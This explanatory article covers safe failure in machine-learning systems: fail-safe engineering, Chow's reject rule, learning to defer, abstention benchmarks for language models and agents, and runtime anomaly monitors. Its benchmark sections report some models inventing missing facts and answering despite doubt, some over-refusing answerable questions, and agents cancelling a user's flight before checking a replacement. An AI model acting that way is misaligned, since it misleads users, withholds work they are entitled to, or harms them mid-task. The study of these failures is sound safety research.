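# Safe failure in machine learning systems, and how it relates to anomaly detection and human override

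## What does it mean to fail safely, and why is it harder for a learned system?

A system fails safely if people stay acceptably safe when part of it stops working as intended. Engineers designed railways and steam boilers to fail safely long before computers existed, mostly by making the fault itself stop the machine. Machine-learning systems, which get their behaviour from examples instead of written rules, now do work in which a failure can hurt someone, such as finding pedestrians for a self-driving car or reading medical scans. The older designs do not carry over directly to machine-learning models, because a model that gives a wrong answer usually keeps running normally.

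Anomaly detection means flagging inputs, internal states or outputs that differ from what people expect, and human override is a person's ability to stop, correct or replace what a system is doing. Either can help a system fail safely. But detecting an anomaly doesn't prevent harm unless a person or the system responds to it, and some of the most dependable safe failures in engineering involve neither a detector nor a person.

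### Machines that stop by themselves

A fuse is a short piece of metal that carries a circuit's current. Too much current melts it, which breaks the circuit. A train's dead man's switch is a handle or pedal that the driver must hold down. If the driver faints or falls asleep and lets go, the train brakes.

In the simplest early railway air brake, the driver sent compressed air down a pipe to press the brakes against the wheels, so a burst hose left the train with no brakes. In 1872, George Westinghouse patented a safer design in which pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off and every car carries its own reservoir of compressed air. If a hose splits or a car comes uncoupled, the pressure in the pipe falls and the air in the reservoirs applies the brakes.

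Leveson (2006), in *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, lecture slides for an MIT course, classes such devices as passive safeguards. They keep people safe by their presence and fail into a safe state. Her other examples include the railway semaphore, whose arm drops to "stop" when its cable breaks, and the deep-sea bathyscaphe, whose electromagnets release the ballast when the power fails, so the vessel floats up. An active safeguard, by contrast, has to detect a hazard and then correct it. Leveson considers detection and recovery less reliable than physical principles, though she grants that passive devices leave the designer less freedom and are not always feasible.

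Fail-safe design means designing a system so that a fault leads to a safe state. A safe state is a condition in which the system can remain, at least for a time, without unacceptable risk. Whether a condition is safe depends on the surroundings. A stationary train is in a safe state on most stretches of track, but may not be in a tunnel that is filling with smoke.

### Fault, error and failure

Computer engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, sets out definitions that committees had been working on since 1980. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant until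 some input activates them, and many errors never become failures because their effects stay inside the system.

Suppose a car's pedestrian detector was trained on examples that include nobody in a wheelchair. This gap leaves a fault in the detector that lies dormant until someone in a wheelchair crosses the road. The detector's internal state then goes wrong, which is an error, and it reports an empty road, which is a failure of the detector. That failure is a fault in the car as a whole, but the car fails only if its own behaviour goes wrong, for instance if it does not brake. Avižienis and colleagues describe this sequence as a chain in which one component's failure becomes a fault in the system around it. A designer who wants safe failure has to break the chain before anyone is harmed, either inside the detector or elsewhere.

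The same taxonomy sorts failures by how they appear to the user. In a content failure the information is wrong; in a timing failure it comes too early or too late; in a halt the service stops. A failure is signaled if the system detects it and gives a warning, and unsignaled otherwise. Avižienis and colleagues count a system as fail-safe when its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm they do is about as large as the benefit of correct service. On that definition, stopping is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be fail-safe. Stopping an aircraft's flight controls in mid-air would be dangerous, so engineers make them fail-operational, which means they can keep performing an essential function after a fault.

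Another pair of terms concerns permission. When the component that should approve an action is unavailable, a fail-closed design blocks the action and a fail-open design lets it through. Neither is safe in itself. An electronic lock that stays shut in a power cut keeps burglars out and, if there is a fire, keeps the occupants in. (Electricians use the words differently: an open circuit is one that carries no current.)

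The word "acceptably" in the definition of safe failure also needs defining. The US National Academies' committee report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats safety as a matter of degree. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system is safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. No system has zero risk. Availability and safety can also conflict, as Avižienis and colleagues note, so more caution can make a system less useful, as with a car that rarely hits anyone but seldom reaches its destination because it pulls over at every shadow.

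### Four strategies for safety

Stopping in a safe state is one of several ways to make a system safe. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorts them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. The boundaries between these categories are partly a matter of convenience. Two years earlier, *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) used a different list of four, which put the dead man's handle and the boiler's safety valve under "negative feedback" and gave independent barriers their own category.

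In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, applies the 2008 categories to machine learning. He starts with inherently safe design, which removes a hazard instead of containing it, as in building an airship without hydrogen. For a learned model, he proposes two such measures. Designers can require models that people can interpret, and they can leave out features that do not cause the outcome, so that quirks of the training data cannot drive decisions. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016), a longer version of the argument, adds that explaining an opaque model afterwards does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses to make predictions.

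Safety reserves are margins in structural engineering, such as a bridge's capacity to bear twice the greatest load it will meet. The counterpart in machine learning is a guarantee about the worst case. Let θ stand for whatever the designer does not know, such as which population of patients the model will serve. Let R(h, θ) be the expected loss of a model h if θ is the truth, and R*(θ) the expected loss of the best model that could be built knowing θ. The designer looks for the h that minimizes the largest value of R(h, θ) − R*(θ) over all the θ under consideration. Replacing the difference with the ratio R(h, θ) / R*(θ) gives the analogue of a safety factor. Either way, the guarantee covers only the possibilities that the designer thought to include in θ.

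Varshney's examples of safe fail are fuses, dead man's switches and safety valves. He compares them to the reject option, which lets a model withhold a prediction and pass the case on, typically to a person. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core of the system, such as audits, training and posted warnings. As procedural safeguards for machine learning, he recommends interfaces that help people avoid mistakes when setting up a model, and open code and data that outsiders can inspect.

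He connects the four through a definition from the engineering literature, in which safety is the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown or only partly known, and the uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle obtain. Hansson illustrates the difference with a roulette table, where the odds are known, and a choice between two dinner parties, where they are not.

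Hansson also argues that uncertainty matters in its own right. In his example, a shipbuilder has a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated probability of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion per expected life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer would fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, with disastrous results. Varshney acknowledges that some decision theorists would reply that all uncertainty can be expressed as probabilities. On their view, the engineer should estimate the chance that the calculation is mistaken and work out the cost again, which might well justify the lifeboats. Both sides agree that a low calculated failure rate does not justify leaving out the means of surviving a failure unless someone has also considered how far to trust the calculation.

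### What a confidence score measures

Training a model exposes it to exactly this kind of uncertainty. The training algorithm has a set of m examples, each an input x with its correct answer y, and a loss function L that measures how far the model's answer h(x) lies from y. It adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over the examples:

(1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Those examples come from the training distribution, which describes roughly what kinds of cases turn up and how often. As m grows, the average above approaches the expected loss on new cases from the same distribution. The theory doesn't guarantee this for cases from a different one. Distribution shift occurs when the cases a model handles in use follow a different pattern from those in its training data. This can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner, or when a self-driving car trained in sunshine has to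 drive in snow. A single input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

Varshney points out that a model can fail even without distribution shift. Some kinds of case are so rare that the training set contains none of them, and the model's answers there depend entirely on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into that type of model. Expected loss is also an average, so a diagnostic model that a clinic uses on only a handful of patients can do much worse on them than its expected loss suggests.

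It would help if the model indicated which of its answers were doubtful, and most classifiers do give each possible answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. For a model that chooses between two answers, a common formula for the score is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z reflects how far the input lies from the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to the other. The score rises from 0.5 at the boundary, where z = 0, to 0.88 at z = 2, 0.993 at z = 5 and 0.99995 at z = 10.

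The formula does not account for how many training examples lay near the input. This matters little where examples are plentiful, because the boundary runs through the region where the two classes overlap, and a low score there reflects real doubt. But where examples are sparse or absent, the inductive bias determines the boundary's position, and Varshney calls distance from it "fairly meaningless". An input unlike anything in the training data can lie far from the boundary and get a score close to 1. For rare combinations of features, he advises sending every case to a person, whatever the score.

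Deep neural networks, the large multi-layered models behind most current image and language systems, also have this problem. In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) report that these networks tend to produce overconfident scores, and that they can be wrong with high confidence under distribution shift or when an attacker has altered the input to mislead them.

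### Why the old pattern does not carry over

A melted fuse is visibly broken, but a wrong prediction has the same form as a right one: a label, number or sentence in the expected format at the expected moment. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, it is an unsignaled content failure, and many standard devices for catching computer faults are built to detect other problems. A watchdog timer, for example, triggers a protective action if a program hangs and stops resetting it. A program that wrongly reports an empty road thirty times a second still resets the timer every time. Mohseni and colleagues make the same point about monitoring in conventional software, which uses rules to detect hardware errors, crashes and departures from the operational design domain (the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work). Predicting that a model is about to misclassify an input is a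 different kind of task.

An air brake fails safely because the vehicle needs air pressure to keep moving, so losing pressure stops it. A neural network's mistakes trigger no such physical response, because it draws the same power and uses the same memory whether it is right or wrong. Engineers can still add a passive safeguard that brakes a vehicle if its computer stops working, and they have good reason to, but it does not protect against the computer's mistakes. Those require an active safeguard, and Leveson's slides state that when a system cannot fail into a safe state passively, its hazard detectors must have "ultra-high reliability".

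Detectors of that quality are hard to build without a specification of correct behaviour, which learned systems often lack because people use machine learning largely for tasks they cannot specify. For example, nobody has defined what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixels. Mohseni and colleagues say the result can be a mismatch between what the designers wanted and what the model learned. They cite an analysis by Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, which found that about 40% of the software safety methods in an automotive standard do not apply to learned models. The National Academies add that the limits of a model's competence are also hard to state. Images have so many dimensions that every picture is far from every other, and developers often train on data gathered for another purpose, so no one can say precisely which cases the data covers.

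A designer who cannot define a pedestrian can still require a self-driving car to stay below a certain speed or never steer into a solid object, and a simple program can check such rules while the car is moving. These checks will catch some consequences of a wrong prediction. To catch the wrong prediction itself, designers have to rely on indirect signs, such as an unusual input or a disagreement between two models.

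Conventional engineering also assumes that faults are rare, but a learned model makes errors in ordinary operation. The National Academies compare an error rate of 5%, which they call excellent on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that current techniques allow for critical subsystems. They judge the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is loose, because the benchmark counts errors per picture, while targets for critical subsystems usually count dangerous failures per hour. A model that misreads 5% of the pictures from a camera taking 30 a second would make 5,400 errors an hour. Many of those would be harmless, and neighbouring frames would often repeat the same mistake, but no plausible correction for these factors would close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. Better models narrow the gap,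 but the rest of the system still has to be built to survive the model's errors.

### Five requirements for safe failure

The air brake shows what such a system has to supply. When a hose bursts, the fall in pressure registers the fault and starts the response in one step. There is a state worth reaching, a stopped train. The reservoirs are already on the cars, so the braking does not wait for a command, and the air in them does not depend on the hose that burst. The train cannot leave again until someone has restored the pressure. A learned system gets none of this from its construction, and its designers have to provide each part separately:

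1. **Someone or something notices the failure.** This may be a person or a runtime monitor, a component that checks a model during operation and can reject its output. Avižienis and colleagues observe that detecting mechanisms fail in two ways of their own, by raising a false alarm and by missing a real loss. With most detectors, a setting that reduces one increases the other.

2. **A safe state exists.** Leveson's examples are shutdown for a nuclear plant and a sleep state for a spacecraft in cruise, and she notes that the right state can change with conditions. For a loan application it is enough to leave the decision to a clerk. A car on a motorway has to travel some distance before it is anywhere safe.

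3. **The system can reach that state in time.** Detecting the failure, switching to the fallback (the simpler or more cautious behaviour that replaces the model's output) and carrying the fallback out must together take less time than the hazard takes to do harm. A car at 30 metres per second covers 15 metres in half a second of detection. Mohseni and colleagues cite one way of estimating uncertainty for a steering network that needs 128 runs of the network for each estimate. Review by a person suits slow decisions, as Varshney and Alemzadeh say; on a scale of milliseconds they see room only for something like a dead man's switch.

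4. **The safeguard does not share the model's fault.** Identical copies of a component protect against hardware that wears out at random, and do nothing about a flaw in the design that all the copies contain. Leveson cites the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose main and backup navigation units ran the same software and stopped on the same error in 1996. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards at once. A second model trained on the same data may well have the same gaps, and a threshold on the model's own confidence score is hardly a separate safeguard at all.

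5. **The system returns to normal operation in a controlled way.** Leveson warns against simply resuming from where the system left off. Restarting a computer cures faults that depend on passing conditions, but a gap in what a model has learned is still there afterwards, and the same input will produce the same error. Someone therefore has to establish that the troublesome conditions are over or that the model has changed. Leveson also sees a danger in making recovery slow, because operators are then more likely to bypass the protection or turn it off.

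Every part that a designer adds to meet these requirements can also break. Leveson describes a hazard detector with three subsystems: a sensor, a device that tests the sensor by simulating the hazard, and a monitor that detects interruptions in the tests. She remarks that the growing complexity makes the protection less likely to work when needed. A safeguard can also do harm if it activates at the wrong time. Her example is the emergency destruct facility on a French weather balloon, which is dangerous if someone sets it off by accident.

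## When should a model decline to answer?

A learned system can fail safely by withholding doubtful answers. This is called the reject option, and it is one of the simplest ways to fail safely. But someone has to spend time on each case the model declines, and a model that declines every case is useless. The designer therefore has to decide how doubtful an answer must be before the model withholds it.

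### Chow's rule

Suppose a model reads scans for a hospital, and a doctor who is always right can review any scan. On a scale that combines harm and money, the hospital assigns a loss of 100 to a wrong answer, 5 to a review, and 0 to a right answer. If the model has a probability e of being wrong about a particular scan, letting it answer has an expected loss of 100 × e. This is greater than the loss from a review when e exceeds 5%, so the model should abstain on those scans.

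The model should abstain when e > c/L, where e is the probability that its answer is wrong, c is the cost of passing the case on, and L is the cost of a wrong answer. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s and published an analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. As *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) sets out, the total expected cost splits into separate parts for each input, so choosing the lower-cost action for each input minimizes the total. This assumes that the decision about one case doesn't change the cost of another, which is no longer true when a doctor has more scans than they have time to review.

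Doctors also make mistakes. If the doctor errs in 1% of cases, review costs 5 for the doctor's time plus 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the errors. The total is 6, so the threshold rises to 6%.

Mistakes can also differ in severity. Suppose missing a tumour carries a penalty of 100, a false alarm 10, and review by a perfect doctor 5. If the model puts the probability of a tumour at p, answering "healthy" has an expected penalty of 100 × p and answering "tumour" has an expected penalty of 10 × (1 − p). Both exceed 5 when p is between 5% and 50%, so the model should pass those scans to the doctor. Clearing a patient therefore requires 95% confidence, while raising an alarm requires only 50%.

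The cost of review may vary from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule with a separate threshold for each input. If no doctor will see a scan until morning, the delay might raise the cost of review from 5 to 40. The model should then answer unless its probability of error exceeds 40%.

### Risk and coverage

Designers often don't know each case's probability of error, but they can test the model on past cases with known answers. They rank the cases by the model's confidence and let it answer only those above some cut-off. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every cut-off gives a risk-coverage curve. Selective classification is the study of how to build models that do well on this curve.

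Here is an invented example with 1,000 scans, using the original costs of 100 for any error and 5 for a perfect review:

| Coverage | Errors among answers | Selective risk | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 8% | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| 80% | 24 | 3% | 2,400 | 1,000 | 3,400 |
| 60% | 6 | 1% | 600 | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.25% | 100 | 3,000 | 3,100 |

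Going from 80% coverage to 60% sends the doctor another 200 scans, on which the model would have made 18 errors. That 9% error rate is above Chow's threshold of 5%, so the review is worthwhile. On the next 200 scans, the model would make only 5 errors, or 2.5%, which is too few to justify review.

A hospital that can't quantify the harm of errors can instead set a limit on selective risk, say 1%, and look for the greatest coverage that meets it. A small test can make a model seem to meet the limit when it doesn't. Six errors in 600 answers is a measured error rate of 1%, but a model with a true error rate of 2% would do at least that well about one time in twenty. Careful designers therefore set the cut-off on one batch of cases and check it on another, using a statistical upper bound on the error rate.

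### Why the probabilities have to be right

To apply Chow's rule directly, a model needs an accurate estimate of e. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right. Suppose a model estimates a 2% chance of error on a group of scans where it is actually wrong 20% of the time. Under the rule, it answers, with an expected loss of 20 per scan, compared with 5 for review.

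Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says they cannot be known exactly in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are significantly wrong and proposed a different threshold for each class.

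To apply the rule, though, a model only needs to determine whether a probability is above a cut-off. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), passing a case on counts as 0.2 of an error, so a model choosing between two answers only has to determine whether either has a probability above 0.8. Whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference. A designer can train a model to make only that judgement, or use the risk-coverage curve to choose a good cut-off for its score, without treating the score as a probability.

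Neither approach helps much with rare inputs. Calibration is measured on average, so if one scan in 1,000 is of an unusual kind, a model can be wrong about all of those scans at 99% confidence and still look well calibrated overall. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that distance from the decision boundary is no guide to such cases either. Catching them requires a separate check for unusual inputs.

### Deferring to a particular expert

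Chow's rule with a fixed c treats every review as equally good. Learning to defer, which David Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, also accounts for where the expert is likely to be wrong.

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes the standard set-up, in which a classifier with n possible answers gets an extra one, n + 1, which means "ask the expert". Choosing it always adds a penalty of β, plus α if the expert is wrong. With α = 100 and β = 5, deferring to an expert who errs 1% of the time has an average penalty of 6, as before. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of error on each of two scans, while the doctor has a 1% chance of error on the first and an 8% chance on the second, perhaps because it shows a disease she rarely sees. The average penalty for deferring is 6 on the first scan and 13 on the second, compared with 10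 for letting the model answer either one. The model should defer only on the first, although it is equally likely to be wrong on both.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a system from samples of the expert's past decisions. The system learns a classifier and a rejector, which decides whether to use the classifier's answer. The usual algorithms can't minimize the combined loss directly, because it jumps when a decision flips and is flat everywhere else. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth substitute and proved the substitute consistent, meaning that minimizing it leads to the best deferral rule given enough data and a flexible enough model.

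The method needs records of the expert's decisions on cases whose true answer is known. It also assumes that the expert's behavior doesn't change, so what the system learned about the expert becomes inaccurate if they get tired or start trusting the machine too much.

### Asking before an irreversible mistake

An agent that takes a long series of actions faces a harder version of the problem. Most learning algorithms improve by trying things and seeing what goes wrong, which doesn't work if one mistake can destroy the equipment or kill someone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The agent tries to maximize the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so small risks add up. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting safely through each day has only about a 37% chance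 of getting through 1,000 days.

They first show that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, the right action in one situation implies nothing about the right action in the next.

The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a class that an algorithm could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. Under that assumption, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which both the regret (the amount by which it does worse than the mentor) and the share of rounds in which it asks for help approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The total number of questions can keep rising. If it grew as the square root of the number of rounds, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 times in a million.

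*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that acts on its own when the situation is close to one it has already asked a mentor about, and otherwise asks. It learns only from the mentor's answers, because nobody observes the true probability of a catastrophe, only whether one happened. The paper also explains why the guarantee has to be unusually strong. Ordinary learning theory lets the total number of mistakes keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but when mistakes are irreparable, the total shortfall has to shrink towards zero.

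Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter reached a related result in 2020 with a different design. Their agent plans for the worst of a set of possible world models, and it may hand control to a mentor at any step. Given an assumption about those models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The agent is idealized and has unlimited computing power.

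These guarantees depend on conditions that are hard to check in practice. The mentor has to be available and competent, since the agent learns to be only about as safe as the mentor. Plaut's agent also needs a measure of similarity under which similar situations call for similar actions. The results describe behavior over a very long time, so a designer can't use them to predict how many questions a particular robot will need to ask in its first month.

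### How well language models abstain

A question to a language model may have no correct answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack necessary facts, rest on a false premise or have no known answer, and others are subjective, unclear or out of date. A model counts as abstaining if it says "I don't know", asks for the missing fact or points out the problem. Another language model judges the responses, and its verdicts matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

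Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, which abstained on almost all of one set of famous unsolved questions but almost none of the unanswerable questions in a medical set. Making a model larger barely helped. The researchers also compared two reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics. They often invented the fact missing from a question, and sometimes expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped models do so without causing many unnecessary refusals.

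Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern in newer models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Every reasoning model they tested abstained less well than a group of 83 people. The comparison somewhat favours the people, who chose between two labelled options on a small set of questions, while the models wrote free text. However, the models' prompt warned that information might be missing. The models needed at most about a quarter of their written reasoning to identify the missing information, and then kept reasoning.

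Confidence scores are a poor guide to whether a question can be answered at all. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. The probability that a model assigned to its own words scored 0.64 to 0.84 at separating right answers from wrong ones, but only 0.54 to 0.67 at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activations scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the same questions, but much of that came from their wording, since a classifier that saw only which words each question contained reached 0.87. On real questions from Reddit, where the wording was less of a clue, the classifier reading the activations scored 0.69 to 0.73 and the confidence scores 0.50 to 0.58.

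Wagner also tried telling a model to check each question's premise, but the model challenged sound premises as readily as false ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Using separate thresholds for whether a question can be answered and whether the answer is right worked better. With two thresholds, an 8-billion-parameter model kept 75% of its correct answers, compared with 31% for a single confidence threshold under the same error limits. However, those limits were loose, at 15% for answering unanswerable questions and 50% for wrong answers.

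The strongest models have become much better at declining factual questions they can't answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 36 models 6,000 difficult questions, without access to search, and told them to answer only if confident. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Only three models scored above zero, the best at 4.8, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% correctly and gave a wrong answer to 81% of the rest. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 44. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revised version with the easiest questions removed, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, and Gemini 4 Argon gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right.

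Under this score, a model with probability p of being right gains p − (1 − p) points on average by answering, so answering raises its expected score whenever p exceeds 50%. The hospital in the earlier example wanted a threshold of 95%. To match that, the benchmark would have to subtract 19 points for a wrong answer for every point it gives for a right one.

Models do less well when the gap lies in the data or appears halfway through a task. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers removed the data needed to answer scientific questions. Claude Opus 5.5 still gave the expected answer 85% of the time. When the questions included the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the model gave the expected answer 37% of the time and chose the new option 59% of the time. It never chose that option when the data were complete.

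*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests when agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks, decline to act. It contains 263 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ in one detail. An agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, and it gets credit only for handling both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses between the two at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at abstaining.

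Under Chow's rule, an agent should stop at a lower level of doubt when a mistake would do more harm. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) in effect tested this by varying how clearly an instruction identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do. Unclear targets led agents to act on the wrong thing, and signs that the damage could be widespread only weakly affected what they did.

### Training models to abstain

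Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so even a wild guess has a higher average reward than "I don't know". *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward c, between 0 and 1, for falling back to a safe action such as abstaining or undoing changes. An attempt with probability p of success has an average reward of p, so this reward favors attempting only when p is greater than c, which is Chow's rule.

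Training on this reward often failed. In a maze with an easily reached safe square, standard methods soon stopped solving mazes altogether whenever c was 0.3 or more, and with c = 0.1 the model almost never used the safe square. Once a model nearly always falls back, it makes so few attempts that training has almost nothing to learn from. Arora and colleagues changed the objective to

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

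The first term drops without limit as the probability of success approaches zero, which keeps pushing the model to attempt the task. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting (c = 0.8) cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems and lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points. The model therefore declined at least 73% of the problems, and at least a third of its answers were wrong. A model that maximized the reward would answer only when its chance of success was above 80%, so this one still answered too often.

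Tsvilodub and colleagues instead reward models for stopping their reasoning once they have worked out whether information is missing. This improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the written reasoning by 44%, while the models kept their ability to answer questions that had answers.

### When abstaining does harm

A model that abstains too readily fails to answer questions it could have answered. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) tested how models answer from documents supplied with the question. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained every time the documents contradicted each other, but it also declined about 26% of questions for which it had enough information. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), running Claude Sonnet 4.5 as several cooperating agents raised correct abstention on unanswerable questions from 52.8% to 91.1%, but lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 66.2% to 46.0%.

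A model may decline to answer more often for some groups than for others. If it was trained on few patients from a group and its confidence is appropriately low for them, it will refer them to a doctor more often than other patients. Referral may still be the right decision for each of them, but unless the hospital provides enough doctors, patients who were already poorly represented in the training data will also wait longer for care.

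A model can also abstain too late. Liu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some agents cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat, and only then reported that they couldn't complete the request, leaving the user without a flight. The agent should check for a seat before cancelling the flight.

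## Can anomaly detection warn that a model is about to fail?

Because a model's confidence score is least reliable on inputs unlike its training data, designers often add a separate runtime monitor. The monitor typically gives each input an anomaly score and rejects the model's output if the score passes a threshold. These monitors catch some failures in time, but they also miss many and reject a lot of good answers, partly because a model can be right about an unusual input and wrong about an ordinary one.

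### Three conditions a monitor can check

A monitor can check whether the system has left its operational design domain (ODD), check whether the input is out-of-distribution (OOD), or look for signs that the model is wrong on that input. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) calls an input the model gets wrong out-of-model-scope (OMS). A model's scope is the set of inputs x for which its answer, f(x), equals the correct answer, Ω(x). Two models trained on the same data can have different scopes.

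Hodge, Paterson and Habli's 2025 review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrates similar distinctions with a traffic-sign reader for European cars. The table extends that example.

| Input | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese sign | No | No | No |
| A familiar sign on a road where the car isn't meant to drive | No | Yes | Yes |
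| A familiar sign in unusually bright sunlight | Yes | No | Yes |
| A common sign that the model failed to learn | Yes | Yes | No |

A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would needlessly reject the sign in bright sunlight and accept the wrong answer in the last row. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor would also accept that wrong answer.

The boundary of the training distribution is also hard to draw. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at the first, second and third brightness settings. The classifier's errors at each setting can be counted using the labels, but there is no clear setting at which the images became OOD.

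Researchers use these terms differently. Hodge and colleagues use "OOD" for nearly everything a monitor might flag. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for checks on the input alone. The paper classifies any method that uses the model's internal values or output as an OMS monitor, because such a method may raise an alarm either when the input is strange or when the model processes an ordinary one incorrectly. By this definition, many of the best-known "OOD detectors" are OMS monitors.

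### How detectors compute a score

Most of these methods start from numbers that a classifier already produces. Its last layer gives each class a number called a logit, and a larger logit means stronger support for that class. The layer before that produces a list of numbers, called features, that summarize the input.

**Softmax confidence** is the largest of the values that the softmax formula computes from logits z₁, …, z_K. The formula divides each e^(z_k) by the sum e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K), so the values add up to 1. The monitor raises an alarm if the confidence is low. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the confidence is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or 0.94.

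**Energy.** The monitor takes the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by, log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)), and again raises an alarm if the result is low. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give 4.07, and logits of 14, 11 and 10 give 14.07. Softmax confidence is 0.94 for both, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If familiar inputs usually score around 14, the energy method flags the first input, while the softmax method treats both the same.

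**Distance in feature space.** Before deployment, the designer records the features of the training examples. The Mahalanobis method finds the mean μ of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. For a new input with features v, the distance to a class is

√((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ))

and the anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class. Dividing by the covariance allows for features that vary a lot anyway. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5. An input that lies 5 units from the mean on the first feature is at distance 5, while one that lies 5 units away on the second is at distance 1.

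The Mahalanobis method assumes that each class forms a roughly elliptical cloud. The nearest-neighbour method doesn't need that assumption. It measures the distance from v to the closest recorded examples, or to the k-th closest. A cruder and faster method draws boxes around the recorded features and flags anything outside them.

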